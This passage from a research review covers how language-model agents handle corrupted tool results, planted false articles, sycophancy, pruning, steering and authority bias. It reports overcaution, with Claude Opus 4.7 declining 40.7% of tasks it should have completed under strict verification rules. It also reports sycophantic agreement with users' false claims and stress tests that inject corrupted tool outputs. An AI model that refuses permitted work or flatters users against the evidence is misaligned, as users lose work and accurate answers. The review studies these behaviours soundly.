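The program corrupted only the first suitable result across both attempts, so the second attempt usually had correct data. The plain check scored poorly partly because of grading errors. On 20 tasks that people also graded, the automatic scorer gave the plain check 80%, while the human graders gave it 100%, the same as two separate attempts. Retrying still did better than a single attempt under human grading, at 100% against 80%. Retrying showed no advantage in a follow-up with 16 tasks, but a single attempt had already solved all 16.

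In a harder version, the program corrupted each suitable result with a probability between 25% and 100%. In 1,054 of 1,572 runs, the agent received at least one corrupted result. In 101 of these 1,054 runs, or about 10%, the agent made a relevant new check and still gave the corrupted answer. The checks seldom gave these agents better data. In 78 of the 101 runs, every relevant check also returned corrupted data, and in only one of the other 23 did a check contain an identifiable correct answer.

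In a more tightly controlled experiment, Tao and Yin used 24 questions about public tables of penguins, cars and bicycle hire. Claude Haiku 4.5 first received a corrupted figure and adopted it all 24 times. It then got one fresh result, either while reviewing its earlier work or while starting again with no memory of it. The researchers ran each question twice under each condition.

| Correct answers | Fresh result correct | Fresh result corrupted |
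|---|---|---|
| Starting again | 48 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Reviewing earlier work | 47 of 48 | 0 of 48 |

The program corrupted only the requested figure, so an agent given a wrong mean could have asked for the sum and the count and calculated the mean itself. None of the 96 runs with a corrupted fresh result made a successful query of this kind. When a reviewing agent's fresh result contradicted the earlier one, it made such a query in 10 of 48 runs. Two matching results from the same faulty tool seem to have removed the agent's reason to check another way, much as rerunning a program did in Yang and colleagues' code test.

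Small amounts of correct data left in a result can also make agents look more robust than they are. Each result in this experiment contained three copies of the figure. When the program altered only one copy, the agent's first answer was right on 20 of 24 questions.

### Correct evidence that agents never look for

A correct second result helps an agent only if it calls the tool again. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When Tools Fail* with ToolMaze, a set of 400 tasks that mostly take five or more tool calls. One tool in each task either returned an error message or silently returned a wrong value, such as a negative stock count. The fault affected either the first call only or every call to that tool.

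| Tasks completed (%) | No fault | Error message, first call | Error message, every call | Silent, first call | Silent, every call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 49.0 | 27.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | 76.3 | 75.5 | 39.5 | 27.8 | 25.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3 | 59.8 | 30.0 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned | 68.8 | 65.3 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 34.0 |

When a fault produced an error message, agents did much better if the fault was temporary, because they tried again. When the fault was silent, their results were almost the same whether it was temporary or lasting, so they must rarely have retried. A prompt warning that tools might fail raised Gemini's completion rate on tasks with temporary silent faults from 6.8% to 43.3%, but lowered its rate on tasks with no fault by 2.5 points.

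Agents can also stop searching early after seeing a single false article. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, built four invented worlds with 15,476 articles about their people, events and organisations. They kept 587 questions that GPT-5 could not reliably answer from memory, so the agents had almost no prior knowledge to fall back on. In the test condition, they placed one false article at the top of the first search's results. Later searches worked normally, several true articles contradicted the false one, and agents could make up to 100 rounds of tool calls. GPT-5's accuracy still fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and agents rarely searched further when sources conflicted.

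Qwen2.5-7B, a far weaker model, lost only 5.7 points when Zhang and colleagues corrupted its first search. This is probably because a distractor does not answer the question, so the agent has to keep searching and then finds the right page. The false article in Shah and Ozgur's test gave a detailed answer, so the agent could stop searching. A single wrong result can therefore do as much harm as many if it looks complete.

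*When Tools Lie* compared agents that were required to check their work with agents that could choose whether to. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each attempted 31 mathematics problems, with and without corrupted results, under four sets of rules. Of the 496 trials, 220 had both a corrupted result and a graded answer. The first set of rules included no check. The second required the agent to review its work after first submitting an answer. The third offered the agent a fresh copy of the model as a reviewer, and the fourth offered a tool that tested the result by a different mathematical method.

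| Correct with one corrupted result (%) | No check | Required review | Optional reviewer | Optional testing tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.4 | 100 | 79.3 | 79.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.5 | 100 | 80.0 | 84.6 |

Agents called the reviewer they were offered in only 7 of 54 trials, and the testing tool in 19 of 55. Some checked in other ways, such as redoing the sum. When the reviewer was available, 37 of the 54 agents checked in some way and all 37 were right, compared with only 6 of the other 17. This gap may overstate how much checking helps, because agents might check mainly when an error is easy to spot.

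The perfect scores for required review also came under easy conditions. The researchers note that agents could solve many of the problems without a tool. The review prompt gave a strong hint by asking the agent to look for anything inconsistent and naming a function for challenging evidence. In 11 of the 55 trials with a required review, the agent repeated the call, and the tool then returned the true value. All four versions also told agents to use tools instead of doing arithmetic by hand, so the agents that accepted wrong results were partly following instructions.

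### Choosing the final answer

Some agents have the information they need and still give the wrong answer. In one trial, Claude Sonnet 5 had to find the remainder when 84 × 86 + 16 is divided by 19. The total is 7,240 and the remainder is 1, but the tool returned 0. When the reviewer was optional, Sonnet calculated the total correctly but wrote that the remainder was 0, and submitted that answer without calling the reviewer. When the rules required a review, it did the division, rejected the tool's result and ran the calculation again. The Qwen models in Yang and colleagues' code test often made a similar mistake.

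An agent can also rely too much on a check. In *AgentAbstain*, Gemini 3 Flash had to reconcile heart-rate peaks with location and symptom logs, and it relied on a tool that compared only the times of events. Two location entries recorded within ten minutes of each other were about 7 km apart, too far for the user to have travelled on foot in that time. The tool's result may have been correct about the times, so running it again would not have helped.

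None of the models tested on this task calculated the speed. Some explained the jump by saying the user was probably in transit. That could be true, since 42 km/h is an ordinary speed for a car, but a model would need to state that it was assuming travel before calling the records consistent.

Failures of this kind were common in the wider benchmark, which covers 17 models and 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one version of the task and stop or ask a question in the other. In some tasks, the problem appeared only in a tool's result, such as a failed call or two conflicting records. Agents failed to stop in 37.4% of runs on these tasks, and in 74% of those failures they had already received the result that revealed the problem.

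Stricter instructions can correct this, but they can also make a model reject good results. *AgentAbstain* tested three models with instructions to verify every request and tool result and to stop if any check failed. Gemini 3 Flash had been too ready to act, and the share of pairs it handled correctly rose from 40.1% to 62.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 was already cautious, and its share fell from 59.1% to 51.2%. It declined 40.7% of the tasks it should have completed, up from 18.8%.

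The required review in *When Tools Lie* did much less harm. Each of the two models wrongly challenged a correct tool result in one of 31 trials (3.2%), and neither lost accuracy. With so few trials, the true rate could be several times higher. On harder problems, a model that challenged a correct result would also be less able to confirm it by hand.

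## Why models give so much weight to what tools return

Claude Sonnet 5 had worked out the correct total of 7,240 before it submitted the tool's wrong remainder, so models don't defer only because they can't find the answer themselves. Research on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with what a user seems to believe, offers a broader explanation. Researchers have usually traced sycophancy to training that rewards answers people like. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that models agree with users' factual errors when a more general and mostly useful process goes wrong. In this process, which they call in-context updating, a model changes its answer because of information in its prompt or conversation. On this account, a user's guess and a tool's output influence the model in much the same way, and errors occur when the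 model gives a claim more weight than the evidence for it deserves.

### One false claim from many sources

Shapira and colleagues tested two Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) and two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra) on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions from many fields. They kept the questions a model answered correctly and added one sentence endorsing a wrong option. To make the wrong option tempting, they chose the one another model, Llama 3.3 70B, rated most likely.

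Each version presented the same claim from a different source: the user's own belief, a friend of the user, a professor, a textbook, or several independent sources that agreed. In the last version, the model called a lookup tool, which returned the wrong option.

Every source made the models more likely to give the wrong answer. Experts and reference works misled them much more often than the user did, and the lookup tool was among the strongest influences. The user influenced the models more than an uncredentialed friend did, so models seem to give users some extra weight.

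The tool's influence is less surprising given its description, "Look up the answer to the current multiple-choice question," which gave models good reason to treat the result as an answer key. Most models moved nearly as much toward the answer when the user merely reported that the tool had returned it. Most of the influence therefore seems to come from a lookup result's value as evidence rather than from its arrival as a tool message. Yang and colleagues' search and sub-agent results fit this explanation, since wrong content was about as persuasive from the user as from the tool, but their code results do not, because there the tool was far more persuasive.

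Shapira and colleagues also told the models how often an unnamed source had been right: 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Models followed the source more often as the figure rose, which is the right direction. Suppose a question has ten options, and a model gives the right one an 80% probability and a tempting wrong one 10%. A source with accuracy *p* then endorses the wrong one. If the source's errors fall evenly on the other nine options, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the endorsed option against the model's favourite by

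*p* ÷ ((1 − *p*) / 9)

The endorsed option starts out one-eighth as likely as the model's favourite. With *p* = 0.9, the endorsement multiplies those odds by 81, making the endorsed option about ten times as likely as the favourite. With *p* = 0.5 the two are about equally likely, and with *p* = 0.2 the endorsed option is about a quarter as likely. A model that follows the 90% source to a wrong answer has made no mistake, given the information it had. Shapira and colleagues likewise judge an update by the support available at the time. They do not suggest that models calculate with Bayes' rule. A model's response can also rise with the source's stated accuracy and still be too large at every level.

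In another test, the user endorsed one wrong option and an outside source endorsed a different one. When models changed their answer, they favored the option endorsed by the more credible source, often by a large margin.

### Answers that the user never sees

A model might agree with a user to please them, without changing its assessment of the question. To test this, Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see the answer and might respond, or that only a private grader would see it. In both conditions, they told models that the score depended only on factual accuracy.

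The user's false belief shifted the answers by about the same amount in both conditions. Models could have ignored the instructions about the audience, so the researchers checked that they understood who would see the answer and could act on it. They asked models directly about the audience and added a second decision to the same prompt, between RELAY, which earned points only if the user received the response, and SAFE, which earned a fixed number regardless.

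This result is good evidence against the idea that models detect who is watching and flatter them. It is weaker evidence about where the deference came from, because a model that learned in training to agree with users could keep doing so when no user is present. But it makes deference to tools easier to understand, since a model can defer to a claim when there is no one to please.

### Removing a thousand weights

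Similar behaviours could still come from separate parts of a model, so Shapira and colleagues disabled weights that support sycophancy in two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They then checked whether the models also became less responsive to reliable sources.

The first set had 512 examples in which the model had known the right answer and then given in to the user. The user suggested a wrong option in half of them and only doubted the right one in the rest. The second set had 512 examples of ordinary factual answers and responses to general instructions, which the researchers wanted the model to keep giving. Neither set contained claims from experts, reference works or tools.

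Next, they estimated what would happen if they set each weight *w* to zero. Let *ℓ* be the loss on a response, which is higher when the model considers the response less likely. Setting *w* to zero changes the loss by approximately

−*w* × ∂*ℓ*/∂*w*

If *w* is 0.5 and the slope ∂*ℓ*/∂*w* is −0.02, removing the weight raises the loss by about 0.01, which makes the response about 1% less likely. A weight got a high pruning score if removing it would, on average, make the sycophantic responses less likely. It got a high preservation score if removing it would make the ordinary responses much more or much less likely.

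The researchers protected the weights with the highest preservation scores, 0.005% of each matrix. Of the remaining weights, they set the 1,000 that ranked highest for pruning to zero, about one weight in ten million. The formula ignores interactions between weights, so they used it only to choose the weights and then measured the effect on the altered models.

| Model gave in to the user (%) | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
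|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same wording, new questions | 57.4 | 37.5 | 51.3 | 29.4 |
| Same wording, a new set of questions (OpenBookQA) | 58.9 | 39.0 | 52.4 | 31.7 |
| User objects after the model answers | 84.7 | 48.6 | 38.1 | 14.8 |
| User gives an argument | 89.7 | 55.4 | 72.1 | 45.5 |

Sycophancy fell even under forms of pressure that were not in the examples. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size from the same matrices changed almost nothing. On twelve tests of other abilities, the largest loss was 3.2 points for Llama and 3.7 for Qwen. Both models could still learn the meaning of made-up labels from examples in the prompt, so they had not lost the general ability to use their context.

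The pruned models then received claims from sources described as reliable, including a tool. The next table shows how much a claim raised the log-odds of the answer it supported.

| Shift towards the claimed answer | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User, wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source, wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
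| Reliable source, right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

A shift of 6.14 multiplies the odds by about 460, and a shift of 2.86 by about 17. If Llama started with odds of 1 to 100 for the right answer, the reliable source would raise that answer's probability to about 82% before pruning, but only to about 15% after.

Pruning was meant to reduce the influence of a user with the wrong answer. In Llama, it did so by 35%, but it also reduced the influence of a reliable source with the right answer by 53%. In Qwen, the reductions were 42% and 25%, so following a user who is wrong and accepting a correct answer from a reliable source are at least partly separable in that model.

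The researchers also chose a new set of 1,000 weights using only examples of reliable sources. About a third of these were also in the sycophancy set, whereas two random sets of 1,000 from billions of weights would have almost no overlap. Repeating the sycophancy selection with different examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%. The two behaviours therefore share some weights but also depend on many different ones.

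This is causal evidence of a shared mechanism, but only in two small models that answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter. The results for reliable sources combine experts, reference works and a tool, so they don't show the effect of tools alone. Pruning did not consistently reduce excessive praise for users' work, so the shared mechanism doesn't account for everything researchers call sycophancy.

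### Training on results that nearly always helped

The pruning experiment does not explain how models came to give outside claims so much weight. They may have learned to do so because their training rarely included tool results they should have rejected.

An early method for teaching tool use shows how models can come to give tool outputs so much weight. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) had the model GPT-J insert tool calls into ordinary web text. One example sentence was about 400 of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passing a test. Just before "29%", the model could insert a calculator call for 400 / 1400 and its result, 0.29.

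The researchers ran every call but kept only those that helped the model predict the words that followed. They compared two losses. *L*⁺ is the loss on the following words when the model sees the call and its result. *L*⁻ is the lower of the losses it gets with no call and with the call but no result. A call stayed in the training data if

*L*⁻ − *L*⁺ ≥ *τ*

where *τ* is a threshold. The first token after the call counts for a third of the loss. If seeing 0.29 raised that token's probability from 10% to 80% and changed nothing else, the loss would fall by ln(8) / 3, or about 0.69. The call would pass a threshold of 0.5 and fail one of 1.0. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 2.0 cut the number of calculator examples from 3,680 to 138.

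If the calculator had returned 0.41, the result would probably not have made "29%" easier to predict, so the filter would have deleted the call. The model then trained on the remaining examples, in which using the result nearly always helped predict the text that followed. Few of these examples would have contained a wrong result followed by text that contradicted it. However, the filter did not check whether a result was true, so an error could remain if the web text contained the same error.

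Schick and colleagues also limited the finished model to one tool call per input, to stop it from calling them in a loop. The model therefore couldn't use a second call to check the first. On a test of factual knowledge, it called a question-answering tool 98.1% of the time, although that tool was itself a language model.

Similar training may explain deference in current models, but this is only a conjecture. Schick and colleagues did not test how their model responded to corrupted results, and current models go through much more training of other kinds. A history of helpful tool results could explain why models trusted a code executor more than a user in Yang and colleagues' test, but it can't easily explain why they repeated false search content just as often when the user supplied it.

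Training models to be faithful to supplied documents could have a similar effect. A model that summarises a lease should report the rent in the lease, not the usual rent in the area. If training rewards agreement with the document and the documents are nearly always right, copying scores as well as careful judgement. This too is conjecture, because none of the experiments described here varied faithfulness training while holding everything else constant.

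### Requests that discourage corrections

A model may also leave an error uncorrected because of how the user framed the task. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, wrote 300 requests that each contained a false claim. One was for the key points of Einstein's Nobel Prize speech about relativity, although he did not win the prize for relativity. They gave models each claim alone and then inside a routine task, with a background story, a required format and an instruction that discouraged unsolicited comments.

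All eight models corrected the claims at least 80% of the time when the claims were presented alone. Inside a task, the models often went along with claims they had corrected before. Chen and colleagues call this suppression. Its rate ranged from 19.3% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 89.6% for GPT-5.1, and was 31.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

These rates probably overstate how often a single request would suppress a correction. Each claim had up to ten task versions, and the researchers report a median of between one and four attempts to trigger suppression, so they appear to have counted a claim as suppressed if any version suppressed the correction. A model that failed to give a correction on only 20% of requests, independently each time, would fail at least once in ten attempts on 89% of claims. Some of the models were also simply obeying the instruction not to comment.

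The experiment shows that task framing can suppress corrections of users' claims, and it is reasonable to guess that it can also suppress corrections of tool results. Many of the tool experiments gave models little room to express doubt in their answers. Shapira and colleagues asked for only an option letter, and Yang and colleagues' search prompt required a short final answer in a fixed format. However, Yang and colleagues' models could write a warning before that final line, and very few did.

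In Chen and colleagues' study, an instruction to check facts helped Qwen3.5-9B but not Llama 3.1 8B. On 134 claims that Qwen had failed to correct inside a task, the instruction raised Qwen's correction rate from 0% to 20.5%, while Llama's went from 39.6% to 38.1%.

### Claimed expertise

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, measured how much a job title adds to a claim. They gave 11 open models questions in mathematics, law and medicine, followed by a line such as "A person who is Professor thinks the answer is B." The line gave no reasons, and only the title and the endorsed answer changed. The clearest pattern came from an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on medical exam questions, where it scored 54.3% without an endorsement:

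| Change in accuracy (points) | First-year student | Third-year student | Chief resident | Certified physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses the right answer | −12.7 | −4.9 | +11.6 | +38.1 |
| Endorses a wrong answer | −1.9 | −3.3 | −9.3 | −35.6 |

The physician had by far the largest effect in both directions. The model even did worse when a first-year student endorsed the right answer, as if a beginner's support counted against the answer.

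Following the physician would raise this model's average accuracy if the physician were right more than about 48% of the time. This threshold is the loss from a wrong endorsement divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, or 35.6 / (38.1 + 35.6). Few physicians would score below that on exam questions in their own field, so the model's deference was probably a good policy. Mammen and colleagues treat it as a bias because the physician's title outweighed correct answers.

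The researchers also measured the probability of each option directly, without letting the models write out any reasoning first. The finding that reasoning models are susceptible too is therefore weak evidence of how those models behave in normal use. Some baseline scores look unreliable. Qwen2.5-14B gained 18.1 points on the same medical questions when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer, which suggests that merely adding a sentence changed how it answered.

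These experiments show that titles matter when a person makes the claim. Models may also treat tools as a kind of expert, but that is a conjecture. *ToolGate* suggests something similar, that agents answering questions about images may treat a tool's output as stronger evidence than their own reading of the picture. The researchers call their evidence diagnostic rather than definitive. When they had a model label the tool outputs twice, the two rounds disagreed in 35% of cases about whether an output was checkable or correct.

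### Reading and changing a model's internal state

If models defer because they can't distinguish bad results from good ones, their internal states should look the same in both cases. Yang and colleagues tested this with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it processes text. They recorded the activations after the code executor returned its first result and before the model wrote anything more. They used only runs where the model went on to accept the number, whether it was correct or corrupted.

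The probes separated the two kinds of run almost perfectly on problems held out from training. AUROC is the chance that a probe gives a random corrupted case a higher score than a random correct one, so guessing gives 0.5. The probes reached 0.997 for Qwen3-30B, 0.993 for GPT-OSS-20B and 1.000 for Gemma-4-31B.

A probe shows only that the activations contain some information that differs between the two groups, which doesn't establish that the models knew the number was false and repeated it anyway. The researchers supplied the labels, and the probe could use any feature that correlated with them. About half the corrupted numbers had the wrong sign, and many were far too large or too small. If the correct answer was a whole number, the corrupted version usually had a decimal part. A model's activations can encode a minus sign without the model having concluded that the answer should be positive.

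The two groups also contained different mixes of problems. The correct runs from Qwen and Gemma covered all 300 calculations. The corrupted runs included only errors that a model had accepted, and models accepted more errors in logarithms than in additions. A probe could therefore gain some accuracy just by detecting the type of problem. A more demanding test would be to train the probe on one kind of error and apply it to another.

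Shapira and colleagues ran a similar test on sycophancy, and their probe did much worse. It identified sycophantic answers with 99.4% accuracy when the user's wording matched its training examples. When the user objected after the model had answered, accuracy at the same threshold fell to 50.8%, about chance. The probe's AUROC was still 0.786, so its scores still carried some useful information.

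Changing the activations is a better test of whether a model uses a difference. Yang and colleagues computed a direction by subtracting the average activations after correct results from the average after corrupted ones. Adding this direction while the model writes should make a result seem more like a corrupted one, and subtracting it should do the opposite. They tested this method, called steering, on 100 new calculations. Each cell gives the percentage of corrupted numbers the model adopted, then the percentage of problems it still got right.

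| Steering strength | Qwen3-30B | Gemma-4-31B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 83 / 2 | 29 / 36 | 51 / 31 |
| 0 | 58 / 23 | 28 / 17 | 46 / 28 |
| +0.25 | 45 / 29 | 25 / 7 | 42 / 29 |
| +0.5 | 40 / 18 | 29 / 7 | 39 / 28 |
| +1 | 3 / 2 | 23 / 10 | 31 / 27 |

Qwen behaved roughly as expected at moderate strengths. Subtracting the direction made it accept more wrong numbers, and adding a little made it accept fewer and get six more problems right. At full strength, it accepted almost no wrong numbers because it could barely do the task. Its accuracy when given correct results fell from 100% to 10%.

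Gemma had the best probe score, but steering did not make it better at telling correct results from false ones. Adding the direction hardly changed adoption and lowered accuracy, while subtracting it raised accuracy from 17% to 36%. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the direction represented "this result is false". In GPT-OSS-20B, adoption fell by 15 points at full strength, but the share of runs with no usable answer rose by 18 points, so the model had not become better at rejecting errors. At most, these results suggest that Qwen has a usable signal of error, and an improvement of six problems in 100 could be partly luck. The researchers also report no comparison with a random direction.

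Chen and colleagues went further, claiming that the model detects users' false statements internally even when it doesn't correct them. They compared cases where Qwen3.5-9B corrected a claim with cases where it left the same claim uncorrected while doing a task. Its activations on the words of the claim were nearly identical, with a similarity above 0.99. The model also assigned those words similar probabilities in both cases.

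This shows that the model processed the claim in much the same way both times. It does not show that the model judged the claim false while processing it, because a true sentence might also produce nearly identical activations in two contexts. Establishing that would require comparing true and false claims. The best evidence that the model knew the facts is that it corrected the claims when they appeared alone.

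In their experiments, steering Qwen along a learned direction did restore some corrections, raising them from 0% to 58.2% on the 134 claims it had let pass. In a smaller comparison, the learned direction reached 50%, while a random one reached only 10%. But with steering, the model's score on a sample of MMLU-Pro questions fell from 77.6% to 61.0%.

Mammen and colleagues steered models against authority by subtracting the difference between expert and beginner writing styles. This moved accuracy back towards normal when a physician endorsed a wrong answer. They do not report whether the steered models still benefited when the physician was right, which is what a developer would most need to know.

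### Models that ignore correct returns

Too little deference to tools is also a fault, and some tests measure only that. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) gave 19 models 750 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate that required a tool. The tool returned an invented value that contradicted what a model was likely to remember. A model passed if it called the tool and used the returned value without inventing extra details.

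Of the 19 models, 17 ignored a tool's result in 5.5% of tasks or less, and the rate was as low as 0.67% for two Qwen models. The exceptions were Llama 3.1 70B at 11.2% and Llama 3.1 8B at 30.4%. Llama 3.1 8B skipped the tool on a further 20.6% of tasks, so it ignored about 38% of the results it received. Skipping the tool was the more common failure for almost every other model, at 12% to 29% of tasks.

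The two Llama models also show that calling a tool often is not the same as trusting it. On 250 further tasks that needed no tool, Llama 3.1 8B called one 98% of the time, while most other models almost never did.

Models ignored tool results most often in finance, where the median rate was 12.2% by a strict automatic rule, compared with 0.7% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that the share prices and company values models remember may compete with the ones tools return. A remembered share price is nearly always out of date, so a model should clearly prefer the tool's.

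In both Soni's *ToolFailBench* and Yang and colleagues' test with corrupted search results, a tool returns a plausible value that conflicts with what the model would otherwise say. Repeating that value counts as a success in *ToolFailBench* but as an error in Yang and colleagues' test. GPT-5.4 mini ignored only 5.5% of the returned values in *ToolFailBench* and adopted 72.0% of the plausible errors in the other test, which is consistent with relying on tool outputs by default. A developer who used *ToolFailBench* alone to guide training could therefore strengthen that tendency.

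Shapira and colleagues found that two models from one company differed greatly in how often they adopted a claim added to a question. The models had initially answered half the questions wrongly, and for those questions the added claim was correct. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of the user's claims and 98% of those from credible sources, while Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% and 27%. Opus looks much less sycophantic, but it also rejected most of the credible corrections. Its adoption rate was only 6 points higher for credible sources than for the user, compared with 20 points for Sonnet.

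Which policy is better depends on how often the source is right. Suppose each model adopts credible claims at these rates whether the claims are right or wrong, and that either the source or the model is right in every disagreement. If the source is right in 90% of disagreements, Sonnet would reach the correct answer in 88% of them and Opus in 32%. If the source is right in only 10%, the figures would be 12% and 68%.

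Shapira and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy with instructions that warned models only about deferring to users, and they also steered the open models. Models gave in to users less often, but they also adopted fewer claims from credible sources. The two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 for the four commercial models and 0.90 for the open ones). One such instruction cut Llama 3.1 8B's rate of giving in to users from 57.4% to 21.8%, but its score on a general-knowledge test without misleading claims fell from 62.4% to 37.2%.

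## Fine-tuning on small sets to find and remove wrong content

Supervised fine-tuning could be more selective than the instructions and steering that Shapira and colleagues tried, because each example can show which claims to keep and which to drop. For a model that combines several specialists' answers, each example would pair a question and the specialists' statements, some of them false, with an answer that leaves out the false ones.

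### What the training loss rewards

Suppose a user asks for the basic facts about warfarin, and three specialists each return one statement:

- Warfarin reduces the blood's ability to clot.
- Doctors monitor its effect with a blood test called the INR.
- Eating more vitamin K makes warfarin stronger.

The third statement is false, because vitamin K weakens warfarin. The target answer therefore contains only the first two.

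The training loss is the negative log-probability of the target. If *q* is the question, *R* the specialists' returns and *y* the target, made up of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, then

*L* = −log *p*(*y* | *q*, *R*) = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *q*, *R*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

This example simplifies the answer to three choices instead of dozens of tokens. The model gives a 60% probability to writing the first statement, 50% to then writing the second, and 10% to stopping there instead of adding the third. The target answer therefore has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.03, and the loss is −ln(0.03), or 3.51. The choice to stop accounts for 2.30 of that. If training raises the probability of stopping to 80% and changes nothing else, the loss falls to 1.43.

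The loss doesn't specify why the model should stop. The model could learn that vitamin K weakens warfarin, but also that answers have two statements, or that the last specialist is always wrong. A developer can rule out these two shortcuts by varying the position of the false statement and including questions on which every specialist is right. The developer could also write targets that name and correct the error, so that the model learns to write the reason too.

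*From Drafts to Answers* (2025) describes the closest published form of such training pairs. A stronger model reads several draft answers to a question and merges them into one answer, correcting their errors. The model in training then learns to produce the merged answer from the drafts. This method doesn't require labeling each claim, but any error the stronger model misses ends up in the training target.

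Automatic editing can also remove too much. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) edits training answers to drop claims that a model doesn't seem to know. One answer described ChatGPT as a large language model from OpenAI that can translate and answer questions. The method flagged only one generic claim, that a large language model processes and generates language, because eight of the model's ten replies to test questions left out the word "large". The edited answer lost both that claim and the one about translation, which all ten replies to its test questions had supported. A model trained on many answers edited this way could learn to leave out true content.

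### How to score removal

Suppose the specialists make 300 statements, 100 false and 200 true, and a model deletes 80 of the false statements and 30 of the true ones.

- Recall, the share of false statements it deletes, is 80 / 100 = 80%.
- Precision, the share of its deletions that are false, is 80 / 110 = 73%.
- The loss of true content is 30 / 200 = 15%.

The remaining answer has 190 statements, of which 20 (11%) are false, down from 33% before.

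Precision depends on how often the specialists are wrong. If only 5% of 1,000 statements were false and the model deleted the same shares of false and true statements as before, it would remove 40 false statements and about 143 true ones, a precision of 22%. A test in which a third of the statements are false can therefore make a filter look much more useful than it would be with more accurate specialists.

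### The nearest test with specialists

No published study appears to have directly tested whether a few examples can teach a model to find and remove wrong content. A direct test would involve using a small labelled set to fine-tune a model that combines specialists' outputs, then counting the true and false statements it deletes on new questions.

The closest experiment, in *MMedAgent-RL* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025), used about 12,000 training questions. The system answers multiple-choice questions about medical images. One model picks a medical department, commercial models such as GPT-4o answer as three specialists from that department, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model gives the final answer. The researchers trained this last model with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and, separately, with reinforcement learning.

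The next test used 200 questions each from PathVQA and OmniMedVQA. The three specialists had answered every one of them wrong, so a model that copied any specialist would score zero. The training data included questions from PathVQA but none from OmniMedVQA.

| Correct when all specialists were wrong (%) | PathVQA | OmniMedVQA |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, without specialists | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Untrained, with specialists | 5.5 | 3.5 |
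| SFT | 10.0 | 7.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 26.5 | 23.0 |

SFT improved results by only 4 to 5 points despite the large amount of training data. Xia and colleagues conclude that the untrained model lacked the knowledge to answer these questions, and that reinforcement learning taught it to build on the correct parts of the specialists' reasoning.

The scores don't fit this explanation well. The examples in the paper have two or four options, so a model guessing at random would score 25% to 50%. A score of 4.5% suggests that the model shared the specialists' mistakes, that the answer key was wrong on some questions, or that the selection favoured questions the model got wrong. Even 26.5% is no better than guessing. On a yes-or-no question, a model can also be right just by rejecting the answer all three specialists give. The last stage of the reinforcement learning rewarded this, because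 it used only questions that every specialist had got wrong.

Across all questions, the SFT model would have scored higher by copying GPT-4o's answers. With GPT-4o as the specialist, the better of two SFT versions averaged 67.0% on the three collections it had trained on and 60.7% on two others, while GPT-4o alone scored 68.6% and 69.1%. (The paper prints 64.5% for the SFT model on the two other collections, but its scores there, 62.0% and 59.4%, average 60.7%.) Reinforcement learning with three GPT-4o specialists reached 72.8% and 68.1%, so it beat copying only on the collections used in training.

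A model can also choose the right answer without understanding the evidence. In one of the paper's cases, the trained model was asked which organ an ultrasound image showed. It correctly chose option C, the pancreas, but its explanation was about a problem in the sole of the foot.

The evidence from other trained systems is even weaker. *TADDLE* (2026), which detects poor machine-written peer reviews, includes a fine-tuned model that can override an analysis tool when the tools' outputs conflict, but this wouldn't help when all the tools make the same mistake. *MEDVISTAGYM* (2026) presents a case in which a trained medical agent noticed that a tool's output did not match the biological target in the question. One case shows that such a correction is possible, but not that it is common. *Reinforced Visual Perception with Tools* (2025) reports cases in which, even after training, specialist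 tools contradicted a model's correct first impression and made its performance worse.

### A medical system that relies on its coordinator

Some developers already rely on a coordinating model to remove specialists' errors without training it to do so. *SOLVE-Med* (Di Marino, Dioguardi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that answers Italian medical questions using ten specialist models. Each is a 1-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on 10,000 questions and answers from online medical forums. A router picks the specialists for each question, and a coordinator, Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, merges their answers.

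Di Marino and colleagues set the router to pick too many specialists rather than too few because they expected the coordinator to filter out incorrect or irrelevant contributions. When the router always picked three, it included the right field for 89% of questions, and 30% of its picks matched the question's field. The maximum possible was 33%, since each question had a single label, and some of the other picks may have been relevant. Still, the coordinator had a lot to filter. According to the paper, they prompted the coordinator to merge the specialists' outputs into a unified, evidence-based answer.

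The researchers never tested the filtering. They compared the system's final answers to 100 questions with the forum's answers, scoring them for shared words and similar meaning. On ROUGE-1, which measures shared words, the best version scored 0.301 and Gemma 2 alone scored 0.255. An answer can score high on ROUGE-1 despite a serious error. If the forum's answer were "Vitamin K weakens the effect of warfarin" and the system wrote "strengthens", six of the seven words would match and the score would be 0.86.

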